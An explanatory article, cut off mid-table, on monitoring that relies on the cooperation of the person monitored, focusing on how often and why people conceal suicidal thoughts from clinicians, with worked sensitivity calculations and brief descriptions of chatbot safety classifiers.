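# Monitoring that depends on the cooperation of the person being monitored

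## What makes monitoring depend on the person being monitored?

Some monitoring works only if the person being monitored cooperates. A doctor who asks a patient about suicidal thoughts depends on an honest answer, and a website that asks visitors their age has little to go on besides their word. Other kinds of monitoring need far less cooperation. Doctors can check a patient's drinking in both ways, with a questionnaire or with a blood test for phosphatidylethanol (PEth), a substance that forms in the body after drinking. A patient who doesn't want to discuss their drinking can write a low number on the questionnaire, but has no such control over the PEth in the blood sample.

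Self-reported drinking and phosphatidylethanol (PEth) tests often disagree. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease*, a review from December 2025, describes a US study of 279 patients with chronic liver disease, 58% of whom under-reported their drinking. Among those who reported light drinking or none, 86% had a PEth level that pointed to at least moderate use.

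Physical tests differ from self-reports only in degree. A blood test still requires the patient to turn up and agree to the needle, and physical tests also make mistakes. In *Substance use assessment*, a 2026 comparison of hair tests with self-reports, 16 participants (21.3%) tested positive for a drug they had not reported. However, 53.3% of participants reported using cannabis and only 42.7% tested positive for it, probably because hair analysis tends to miss occasional users.

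### The parts of a monitor

Any monitor, whether a nurse with a form or a piece of software, has five parts. The hidden state is what the monitor is meant to find out but cannot observe directly, such as a person's age, a plan to harm others, or suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent). The signal is observable evidence of that state, such as an answer on a form or the words in a chat. The detector turns the signal into a score or a judgement, the threshold is the score at which the monitor flags someone, and the response is whatever follows a flag.

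Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described a monitor of this kind in December 2025. The signal is the text of a conversation, and the detector is a classifier, a small AI model that scans the text for potential suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. This is a crisis referral, meaning a recommendation to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person.

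Cooperation enters at three points: the person must speak truthfully, stay in the channel that the monitor covers, and accept the response.

Honesty matters most when monitoring relies on the person's words. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish explicit statements of suicidal ideation from implicit cues, such as a remark about being a burden on others. A detector can find either only if the person writes it down. The criteria in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which cover threats to others by ChatGPT users, allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing. Age checks are a simpler example. Anthropic requires Claude's users to affirm that they are 18 or over, and in December 2025 its classifiers flagged those who later gave a younger age in conversation. Both checks relied on the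 user's own word, though Anthropic was developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is underage.

Monitoring can also miss people who provide no information. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, compared US service members' answers on a mandatory health questionnaire with their medical records. Of 615 people who deployed to Afghanistan with a mental health diagnosis from the previous year, 150 had no questionnaire on file. Paperwork problems may explain most of the missing questionnaires, but a monitor that relies on questionnaires cannot flag someone who has none. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, some people deliberately avoid helplines because a call might end in an involuntary psychiatric hold.

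Finally, responding to a signal may require as much cooperation from the person as obtaining it. The support described in Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* consists of helplines and a short safety plan that users make for themselves, and neither helps a user who closes the banner. The design of a response affects how much cooperation it needs. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* mentions an earlier military study in which more people engaged with care when a professional saw them immediately after screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere.

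Losses at these points compound. If 80% of people with a hidden state pass each of the three points, independently of the others, about half pass all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The Goldberg-Huxley model in psychiatry is similar. As Saltz and Leibowicz explain, it treats the route from distress to treatment as a series of filters: recognition, disclosure, referral and access.

### Hiding and error

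A monitor can miss the truth even when nobody is hiding it. Disclosure means telling the monitor about a hidden state, such as suicidal thoughts, whether asked or not. Nondisclosure is the absence of disclosure for any reason, including that nobody asked the patient. A denial is a "no" to a direct question, and it may be true when given because suicidal thoughts come and go.

Concealment is narrower and means deliberately keeping the hidden state from the monitor, by silence, false denial or disguise. Silence gives the detector no signal. A false denial gives it a wrong answer, which some other record may contradict. Disguise lets the signal through but attaches a harmless meaning to it, as when a user gives a cover story (a false reason meant to make a request look innocent).

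Random error is easier to fix than error that depends on what the person wants the monitor to believe. If a detector misses 10% of cases purely by chance, a second, independent check would cut the misses to 1%. But someone who has decided to answer no to one nurse's question will probably give a second nurse the same answer, so asking again helps much less.

Both forgetting and concealment can distort answers to real questionnaires. Perilli, Toselli and colleagues (2023), in *Phosphatidylethanol (PEth) in Blood as a Marker of Unhealthy Alcohol Use*, name both memory bias and under-reporting as influences on the AUDIT, a standard alcohol questionnaire. The same answers could come from a drinker who forgot or from one who hid their drinking. Nevin's military data are ambiguous in the same way. Of the 465 service members who had both a recent diagnosis and a questionnaire, only 224 (48.2%) reported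 seeking mental health care in the past year. Because of stigma, some of the other 241 probably concealed their care, but others may have forgotten a visit or never thought of it as mental health care, and the study's data can't separate these groups.

### Measuring what a monitor catches

Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 200 of them have the hidden state. Of those 200, 100 are open about it and 100 conceal it. The counts are invented.

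| Group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the hidden state and are open | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Have the hidden state and conceal it | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Do not have the hidden state | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Everyone | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition (here, the hidden state) whom the monitor flags, which is 100 of 200, or 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the monitor does not flag, which is 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. The base rate is the share of everyone monitored who have the condition, which is 2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is 100 of 590, or about 17%.

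That last figure is low because people without the condition outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more false positives than there are true cases. The figure is even lower for rarer conditions. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be wrong about roughly 88% of the people it flagged. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the real cases. Its 0.15% estimate also includes only users who gave explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who successfully concealed them.

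Concealment lowers sensitivity but not specificity. The military questionnaire fits this pattern. Its sensitivity was 48.2%, while the odds ratio Nevin reports implies a specificity of about 98%. A "yes" was therefore much more informative than a "no".

### How concealment limits sensitivity

The 50% in the invented example is an average over two very different groups. Let c be the concealment rate, the share of people with the condition who conceal it from this monitor. Let s_o be the sensitivity among people who are open and s_h the sensitivity among people who conceal. Out of N people with the condition, (1 − c)·N are open, and the monitor flags (1 − c)·N·s_o of them. It also flags c·N·s_h of those who conceal. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the overall sensitivity:

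S = (1 − c)·s_o + c·s_h

With c = 0.5, s_o = 0.9 and s_h = 0.1, this is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, as in the table.

If the developers improve the detector until it catches 99% of the people who are open, overall sensitivity rises only to 0.545. Catching all of them would raise it to 0.55. Halving the concealment rate to 0.25, with the original detector unchanged, gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Raising s_h from 0.1 to 0.5 would also give 0.70, but the detector would have to catch half of the people who are trying to evade it.

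The formula can also be written as S = s_o − c·(s_o − s_h). The loss in sensitivity is the share of people who hide, c, multiplied by how much hiding helps them, s_o − s_h. This gives a fairly exact meaning to a monitor's dependence on cooperation. For a blood test, hiding helps very little once the sample is in the tube, so s_o and s_h are close together and c hardly matters. For a yes-or-no question, s_h is near zero, so overall sensitivity can't be much above 1 − c.

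The formula is a simplification. People may hide only part of the truth, or tell a friend what they keep from a doctor. The value of c can also change, and may rise when a flag leads to a response that people fear.

### Why tests of a detector can look too good

A developer testing a detector needs people whose true state is known, and the easiest to find are those who have disclosed it. In the example, the developer would draw every case from the first row of the table and correctly calculate a sensitivity of 90%, but this figure would be s_o. Anyone who read it as S would expect 20 missed people among the unflagged, when there are 100.

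Medical researchers call a more general version of this problem the spectrum effect, in which a test's accuracy shifts with the mix of people who take it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares infected hospital patients with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, the test's positive predictive value is 78% using the study's figures and 50% using the general population's.

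Many researchers who study mental illness through social media, for example, find their subjects by searching for posts in which people announce a diagnosis. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) points out that this label records what someone did on social media, not a verified illness. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 412 Twitter users who had publicly reported schizophrenia and 345 matched controls, then tested it on clinic patients and healthy volunteers who had shared their own archives. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it; 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC fell from 0.80 on data like the classifier's training data to 0.38 on the clinic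 group. A model trained on patient data reached 0.82 on that group.

The reliance on disclosure does not explain all of that fall. The final test covered only 29 people, and nearly all the posts from the clinic group came from Facebook instead of Twitter. The patients also may not have concealed anything. A related classifier labelled one of them healthy because the posts were mostly about travel and hobbies, which many people post about whether or not they are ill. Still, a detector trained on posts that disclose an illness will tend to rely on such disclosures. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers relied on words such as "depressed" and "anxious", which people who conceal their illness have good reason to avoid.

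Missed cases are hard to count because the monitor's own records don't distinguish people who conceal successfully from people with nothing to conceal. An analyst with the invented data could not tell which 100 of the 9,410 unflagged people were missed cases. Following up on the flagged people would reveal the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Nevin could count misses because medical records existed independently of the questionnaire. PEth, a blood marker, provides a similar independent check on drinking, but suicidal thoughts have no comparable marker. Medical records also omit everyone who never told a doctor, so the true sensitivity of the military questionnaire may have been below 48.2%.

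Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people in a group conceal something without learning who they are. One method is to compare answers to anonymous and identifiable questionnaires. Among the military personnel in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, anonymity raised reports of probable post-traumatic stress disorder but not of common mental disorders, which puzzled the researchers. Another method is the list experiment, which *Nothing but the truth* describes in detail. Two randomly assigned groups say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones, and one group's list has an extra, sensitive item. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies. List experiments can also undercount. Among women in Rajasthan who had all reported an abortion when asked directly, the list experiment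 in *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* produced an average estimate of 67.8% instead of 100%.

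## How often do people deny suicidal thoughts when asked?

About half of people with suicidal ideation deny it when an interviewer asks, according to a review of 22 papers published since 2000 (Obegi, 2021, *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*). About half of the people who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied suicidal ideation in the week or month before.

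Studies of living people often identify denial by comparing a person's answer with what they disclosed elsewhere. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal ideation in an app denied it on the telephone less than 24 hours later. This method misses anyone who concealed their thoughts both times, so the true rate of denial could be higher than half. Studies of people who died by suicide avoid this gap because they can include people who never disclosed suicidal thoughts, but they can't establish from the death alone whether a person was having those thoughts when asked.

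### Last answers before a suicide

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reports an older, higher figure. It covers 76 patients who died by suicide during a hospital stay or just after discharge. Hospital charts recorded how 50 of them answered the last time the subject of suicidal thoughts came up, and 39 of those 50 (78%) had denied having any. Among all 76 patients, the share who denied suicidal thoughts could range from 51%, if the other 26 all reported them, to 86%, if they all denied them.

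The choice of patients probably explains much of the difference from Obegi's figure. Forty-nine of the 76 patients had been admitted for a suicide attempt or suicidal ideation, so many of the denials must have followed an earlier disclosure. Busch and colleagues also counted only the final answer, so a patient who said yes on Monday and no on Wednesday was counted as a denial. Inpatients may also have a reason to say no that other people lack, such as wanting to be discharged.

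Studies of US veterans found similar results to Busch's. *Suicide Risk Assessment Received Prior to Suicide Death* (Smith, Kim and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 244 veterans with a history of depression who died by suicide between 1999 and 2004. Clinicians recorded asking only 73 of them about suicidal ideation at the last visit, and 62 of the 73 denied it. Even among the 11 asked in the last week of life, 8 denied it. In a smaller study of veterans in Oregon, *Suicide risk assessment and content of VA health care contacts*, 13 of the 18 people asked denied suicidal ideation, although the last contact came a median of 42 days before death. *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) covers 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal ideation when a clinician last asked, and half of those who did died within two days.

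A much larger study of veterans seems to contradict all of these. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) analysed 269,374 detailed risk evaluations from 2019 and 2020. Veterans died by suicide within 30 days of 144 of these evaluations, and the clinician had recorded suicidal ideation in 128 of the 144.

| Study | Who died | Answers or evaluations | No suicidal ideation recorded |
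|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues | Inpatients and patients just discharged | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Smith and colleagues | Veterans with a history of depression | 73 | 62 (85%) |
| *Suicide risk assessment and content of VA health care contacts* | Veterans in Oregon | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* | Patients under clinical care | 157 | About two-thirds |
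| Saulnier and colleagues | Veterans who had a detailed evaluation | 144 | 16 (11%) |

The veterans' health service requires the detailed evaluation when a patient at a routine screening reports recent suicidal behaviour or thoughts about how they would attempt suicide. Clinicians can also do the evaluation without a screening, but many people in Saulnier's data had already disclosed something before it began, and people who said no at the screening often never had the evaluation. The 11% denial rate therefore comes from a group selected partly because they had already said yes.

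The rate of denial also depends on the period examined. In Smith's study, clinicians asked 181 veterans about suicidal thoughts at least once during the final year, and 113 of them (62%) disclosed such thoughts at some point. However, most of those asked at the last visit said no.

### What a "no" is worth

If nearly everyone denies suicidal thoughts when asked, a denial from someone who later dies isn't very surprising. To judge how much a denial should reassure anyone, researchers need denial rates for both patients who die and patients who survive. Smith's study matched each veteran who died with a patient who was alive on the same date. Clinicians had asked 49 of the comparison patients about suicidal thoughts at their last visit, and 47 (96%) said no, compared with 85% of those who died.

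In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) combined 71 studies of this kind covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. They treated expressed suicidal ideation as a test for later suicide, so their sensitivity figure is the proportion of people who died by suicide during follow-up who had expressed suicidal ideation. An ordinary screening question, by contrast, is meant to detect the thoughts themselves.

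The pooled sensitivity was 41%, so about 59% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed. Specificity was 86%. McHugh and colleagues could calculate the positive predictive value only from the 29 studies that followed a whole group forward in time. It was 1.7% over an average of 9.1 years.

A likelihood ratio expresses what a "no" is worth. It is the probability of a "no" among people who later die by suicide, divided by the probability of a "no" among people who don't:

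(1 − sensitivity) / specificity = (1 − 0.41) / 0.86 ≈ 0.69

The odds of suicide after a "no" are 0.69 times the odds before the question, so a denial lowers the odds by only about a third. The last column below shows the same calculation for psychiatric patients and for other groups, such as primary care patients and military personnel.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio of a "no" |
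|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% | 0.69 |
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% | 0.67 |
| Other groups | 22% | 96% | 0.3% | 0.81 |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide during the follow-up, an invented base rate of 1%. With the pooled figures, 59 of the 100 deny suicidal thoughts when asked, and so do 8,514 of the other 9,900. The risk of suicide is then 0.69% among those who deny suicidal thoughts (59 of 8,573) and 2.9% among those who report them (41 of 1,427). More of the deaths are still in the group that denied them, because that group is six times as large. In *Predicting suicide attempts among soldiers who deny suicidal ideation*, Bernecker, Zuromski and colleagues note that most suicide attempts and deaths in real screening programmes also occur among patients who deny suicidal ideation.

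This calculation is only illustrative. McHugh and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity separately, and the two averages together imply an odds ratio of about 4.3, whereas their direct estimate was 3.4. Individual studies also varied widely around these averages, with sensitivity ranging from 0 to 97% and specificity from 28 to 100%, and chance accounts for little of that spread. The share of people in a study who expressed suicidal ideation explained 58% of the variation in sensitivity, which makes sense because a looser definition of suicidal ideation flags more people, including more of those who die.

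The same calculation gives very different results in the two studies of veterans. For the detailed evaluations in Saulnier's study, the likelihood ratio is about 0.34, so the absence of recorded suicidal ideation lowered the odds of suicide in the next 30 days by about two-thirds. For the last visits in Smith's study, the ratio is about 0.89, an 11% drop in the odds, though this estimate rests on only 13 people who said yes. The figure of 0.69 therefore can't be assumed to hold in a particular clinic, let alone for a chatbot.

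It is also reasonable to object to calculating sensitivity at all, because deaths over nine years are a poor test of an answer given on one day, and the follow-up period differs between studies. For this reason, *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts* (Daray, Grendas and colleagues, 2025) reported odds ratios instead of sensitivity when pooling 27 studies of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Each extra point of severity, on a five-point scale from a wish to be dead to intent with a plan, multiplied the odds of a later non-fatal attempt by 1.46. If that holds along the whole scale, the odds at the top level are about 4.5 times those at the bottom. Past suicidal behaviour multiplied the odds by 3.14.

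So answers on the Columbia scale are informative, but an odds ratio doesn't show how many of the people who later attempted suicide had answered no to every question. That number matters most for monitoring that depends on disclosure. Only two of the studies reported on deaths, too few to pool.

### People nobody asked and people who told nobody

People can deny suicidal thoughts only if someone asks about them, and often no one does. In Smith's records, 171 of the 244 veterans who died had no documented question about suicidal ideation at their last visit. Among outpatients, mental health clinicians had asked 60% and primary care clinicians 13%. *Are you having thoughts of suicide?* surveyed 306 undergraduates who had ever experienced suicidal ideation, and 63% said that someone had asked them about it.

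Asking more veterans would have helped less than it might seem from these numbers. If the 171 veterans whom clinicians didn't ask had disclosed suicidal ideation at the same rate as the 73 they did ask, there would have been about 26 more disclosures. The total would have risen from 11 to 37 of the 244, or 15%. Even that estimate may be too high, because clinicians were more likely to ask patients with current depression.

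Other studies measure whether people told anyone at all, including friends and family. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) reports on a Dutch health survey in which 719 of 14,322 respondents had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past year. Of those 719, 348 (48%) had not discussed it with anyone. The survey did not establish whether anybody had asked them, so the 48% measures nondisclosure rather than denial. It also covers only people who were willing to report suicidal thoughts in a survey. Another 298 participants declined to answer the question about suicidal thoughts, and 61% of the adults invited did not take part.

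The largest synthesis, *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), combines 94 studies with just over a million participants. It estimates that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone, but the predicted range for a new study is 12% to 82%. Removing outliers left 33 studies, with almost the same average and a range of 36% to 56%. *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, a Healthed article by one of the researchers, gives a lower figure of 38% for thoughts within the past month.

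Some groups disclose suicidal thoughts much more often. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, found that 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had disclosed suicidal ideation. The rate may be high partly because disclosing suicidal thoughts can lead to admission.

### Absent, forgotten or concealed

A person who denies suicidal thoughts and later dies by suicide was not necessarily lying. They may have had no such thoughts when asked, or they may have had some earlier and forgotten them or not thought them serious enough to mention. Others may have deliberately concealed their thoughts. The record of what a person said can also be wrong.

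Many of the people missed in McHugh's data probably had no suicidal thoughts when they were asked. Most of the studies assessed people once and then followed them for years, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that the suicidal thoughts emerged closer to the death. This explanation is weaker for denials in the final days, but it can still explain some of them. Psychiatric Times' *Lethal Suicide Deniers* (2025) argues that many people who die within 24 hours of a denial were telling the truth. The article cites a study of people who survived nearly lethal attempts, 47.6% of whom said that ten minutes or less passed between their first thought of suicide and the attempt. It also describes a man in custody who denied suicidal thoughts at more than 60 checks over 30 days and died shortly after his lawyer called with bad news about his case.

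That article, written by psychiatrists, argues for a separate category for such deaths, partly because it would help experts explain in court that a suicide after a denial does not prove negligence. It cites clinical experience and earlier research but does not count how many denials were true. The man in its example had a history of self-harm, so his 60 denials might have been true, false or a mixture.

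Suicidal thoughts can also come and go within a day. Busch and colleagues summarise one day of notes on a patient who had suicidal ideation on arrival, denied it twice, said they were afraid of hurting themselves, and then denied it again. Some of those denials may have been accurate when the patient gave them, but the notes can't show which.

Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025), in *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, tested the role of memory more directly. They sent adolescents a short phone survey five times a day for 14 days, asking about suicidal thoughts at that moment or just before. Within a week of the last survey, they asked the same questions about the whole two weeks, once in an online questionnaire and once in an interview. Of the 48 adolescents who had reported suicidal thoughts on their phones, 20 (42%) denied them in the questionnaire and 17 (35%) denied them in the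 interview.

The questionnaire produced slightly more denials than the interview, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer can't explain this result. The severity of the thoughts explains more. Adolescents who denied any suicidal ideation in the questionnaire had earlier reported it on an average of about 5 occasions, against 21 for those who acknowledged it. Their worst moments averaged 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.6. Those who denied it also scored no higher on a measure of stigma, and everyone who completed a confidential exit survey said their answers had been accurate. Shin and colleagues conclude that most of the under-reporting was probably not deliberate. But with only 48 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of stigma, and someone who conceals suicidal thoughts may also claim to have answered accurately.

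In the app study that Psychiatric News mentions, the call came less than 24 hours after people reported suicidal thoughts, so they were much less likely to have forgotten them. Some of the thoughts may have passed by then, but nearly 60% of people denied what they had reported, so concealment from the interviewer seems a more likely explanation here than in Shin's study.

Medical charts also introduce errors. Smith and colleagues point out that a clinician may ask about suicidal ideation and not write it down, or may not ask but still write that the patient had none, out of habit or worry about liability. The first error inflates the number of people recorded as never asked, and the second adds denials that never happened.

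Evidence is mixed on whether people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts resemble those who do. Among the 157 patients in *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment*, those who had denied suicidal ideation had very similar diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances to those who had acknowledged it. One would expect this if many of the denials were false, or if similar people happened to be asked at better and worse moments. But the University of Utah's *Many who die by suicide aren't depressed, genetic research suggests* describes a study in which people who died by suicide with no known history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had different genetic risk factors from people with such a history. The researchers had considered whether the first group was just as depressed but undiagnosed, and the genetic data pointed against it. That group accounts for roughly half of suicide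 deaths, according to the university.

Both findings may be right, because they concern different people. The 157 patients were all under a clinician's care, and most had a recorded history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. The people in the Utah group had no such record, and some of them may never have been asked about suicide. Concealment is a better explanation for a "no" from one of the 157 patients than for the lack of a record in the Utah group.

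### How much of the gap is concealment?

The most direct figure comes from a Norwegian hospital study, *Non-disclosure of suicidal ideation in psychiatric inpatients* (2021), in which 51.5% of 171 patients had withheld some information about suicidal ideation during their stay. This figure could include patients who admitted to suicidal thoughts but kept quiet about a plan, so it is not a rate of outright denial.

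Psychiatric News' *Nondisclosure of Suicidal Intent* (2018) reports that, of 128 people who had survived a serious self-inflicted injury, 29% denied that it was a suicide attempt. In 16 of these cases, about 40% of the denials, the psychiatric consultation found suspicious circumstances, such as a witness who contradicted the patient or a story that kept changing. Some of the other denials may also have been false, but nobody was there to contradict them. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here than when people deny suicidal thoughts, because a past act is harder to forget than a passing thought.

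A rough calculation gives a similar share for denials before a suicide. Suppose that, of 100 people who will die by suicide, 48 have no suicidal thoughts when a clinician asks, in line with the ten-minute figure, and truthfully say no. Suppose also that the other 52 have such thoughts and half of them deny it, in line with Obegi's review. Then 26 of the 74 denials are false, or about 35%. The total of 74 denials per 100 people is close to the 72% to 85% in the studies of inpatients and veterans at their last contact, which mildly supports the assumptions.

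Concealment may therefore account for roughly 35% to 40% of the denials that precede a suicide. It accounts for a smaller share of all missed cases, because many people were never asked. At the last visits in Smith's study, 233 of the 244 veterans did not disclose suicidal ideation, and only 62 of those 233 had denied it. On that estimate, false denials would explain about a tenth of the missed cases, or 27% if every denial was false.

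These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. The ten-minute figure depends on survivors' memories of a crisis, and survivors may differ from people who died. Many of the 52 people assumed to have suicidal thoughts might not have had them at a visit weeks earlier, and some of the 26 false denials would be due to forgetting rather than concealment. But the calculation leaves out the veterans whom nobody asked, some of whom may also have been concealing suicidal thoughts. The share probably also varies by setting. It could be much higher on a hospital ward than in a primary care clinic where nobody has raised the subject, because ward patients have often disclosed suicidal thoughts on arrival and know what another "yes" would lead to.

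## Why do people hide suicidal thoughts, and what makes them tell?

People who conceal suicidal thoughts usually fear that a doctor will send them to hospital against their will, that others will judge them, or that their family or employer will find out. Many others say nothing for milder reasons, for example because nobody asked or the thoughts didn't seem important.

### Accounts from people who later attempted suicide

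For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 adults in Washington State who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm at a health care visit. They had reported this on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, in answer to its ninth question, about how often in the past two weeks they had thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Most interviews took place within two months of the attempt.

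Many of the 26 said they had no suicidal thoughts when they filled in the form. Some had been having them around that time but answered for how they felt in the doctor's office, even though the question covers two weeks. A man with earlier attempts said he never feels suicidal for days beforehand because he acts on the feeling at once. He would have said yes if asked whether he felt emotionally out of control. Ten of the 26 had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described an unplanned attempt after heavy drinking. People can't report a plan they haven't made yet, so Richards and colleagues suggest that clinics also screen for heavy drinking.

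Others had suicidal thoughts and chose not to report them. One found the subject embarrassing and didn't want it on record. Another worried that the therapist would tell other people, perhaps including his wife, and said, "I just didn't want anybody to freak out." Several feared hospital because of earlier stays, when they said they had felt trapped or punished. One of them was still paying off the bills from involuntary stays. A few had reasons unrelated to fear. One woman expected her doctors to blame her drinking and offer nothing, and another wanted the doctors to feel that their treatment was working.

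A promise not to overreact might have helped the people who were afraid, but it would not have affected those who had no suicidal thoughts to report. Richards and colleagues don't give the size of either group. Their sample may also under-represent concealment, since 10 of the 42 patients they identified refused an interview and another 6 could not be reached. Someone who hid suicidal thoughts from a doctor may also be unwilling to discuss them with a researcher.

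### How common each reason is

*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 191 (39% of those who answered the question) had not told the professional about the thoughts. The survey asked only these 191 for their reasons, and they could choose several. The published percentages for each reason are out of all 513, so the table below recalculates them out of 191.

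| Reason for not telling a mental health professional | Number | Share of the 191 |
|---|---|---|
| The professional might not keep it confidential | 133 | 70% |
| Other mental health problems interfere more with life | 81 | 42% |
| The thoughts will go away or are just a phase | 80 | 42% |
| The professional might judge them or respond badly | 74 | 39% |
| The thoughts have become a normal part of life | 74 | 39% |
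| A professional can't do anything about the thoughts | 65 | 34% |
| The professional never asked | 61 | 32% |
| An earlier disclosure led to an upsetting response | 25 | 13% |

Confidentiality was by far the most common concern. The median age was 17, so many of these people may have been worried about their parents finding out, but the sample was too small to show whether those under 18 worried more about confidentiality.

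Several of the other reasons suggest that people did not see the thoughts as a priority, which fits the data on severity. People who had not disclosed the thoughts scored lower for suicidal ideation than those who had (10.4 against 13.9 on a 50-point scale), and fewer of them had attempted suicide (28% against 59%). In this sample, a monitor that relied on disclosure would have missed milder cases more often than severe ones.

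That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) anonymously surveyed 154 US adolescents online who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The 43 who had never told a family member or peer tended to have more frequent suicidal thoughts than the others. They made up 28% of the sample, but the researchers had excluded 30 adolescents who had told everyone in their lives. Including those 30 would lower the figure to 23%.

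The adolescents also rated, from 0 to 4, their reasons for not telling a particular person they were close to. Wanting to deal with it themselves averaged 2.6 and fear of a negative reaction 2.4, while resistance to any intervention averaged only 1.5. Intervention may have mattered less here because a friend or cousin has less power than a clinician to start treatment or arrange a hospital stay.

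Among adults, shame was slightly more common than fear of the practical consequences. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) analysed two US online surveys from 2015, one of adults of all ages and one of people aged 50 and over, with 4,510 participants in total. Of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 38% in the first survey and 37% in the second had at some point avoided telling a clinician. The surveys also covered depression, abuse and sexual assault, and the paper combined the reasons for withholding any of the four. Embarrassment was a reason in 71% to 73% of cases, and not wanting a lecture or judgement in 53% to 66%. Reluctance to face a difficult next step, such as medication or therapy, was a reason in 51% to 62%, and not wanting the information in a medical record in 53% to 57%. The pooled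 figures can't show whether people hide suicidal thoughts for different reasons than the other three, and fear of being hospitalised may matter more for suicidal thoughts.

Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues surveyed 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 812 (76%) had told someone (*Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, 2024). Of those 812, about 66% had told a friend, partner or relative, and 35% had told a mental health professional. On average, they rated most of the people they told as neither helpful nor harmful. If telling someone usually helps so little, even a modest fear of the consequences could keep a person quiet.

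In the same survey, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of having told anyone were 0.28 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents, and 0.66 times as high for Hispanic respondents. General distrust of other people did not predict silence. People who had used mental health care or attempted suicide were more likely to have told someone. A monitor that depends on disclosure may therefore be much less sensitive for some groups than for others, even if it treats every answer the same way.

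### When telling can cost a career

Some people also risk their jobs by telling. Airline pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose it if they are diagnosed with some psychiatric conditions. Military personnel face similar risks. For *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at a network of US clinics for veterans, service members and their families. The clinicians said their clients worry about being hospitalised, losing access to their firearms and having to leave the military. Clients' fears about privacy have some basis, since active-duty clients who come through the military health plan must sign a release that lets the clinic communicate with the military facility that referred them.

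Warner and colleagues measured the effect of such fears in *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (2011). The study involved a US Army brigade of 3,502 soldiers returning from Iraq in 2008. All returning troops must complete a Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which goes into their medical record. Warner's team invited 2,500 of the soldiers to answer the same mental health questions anonymously as well, and 1,712 did. Psychiatric News reports the results:

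| Answer | Routine screening | Anonymous survey |
|---|---|---|
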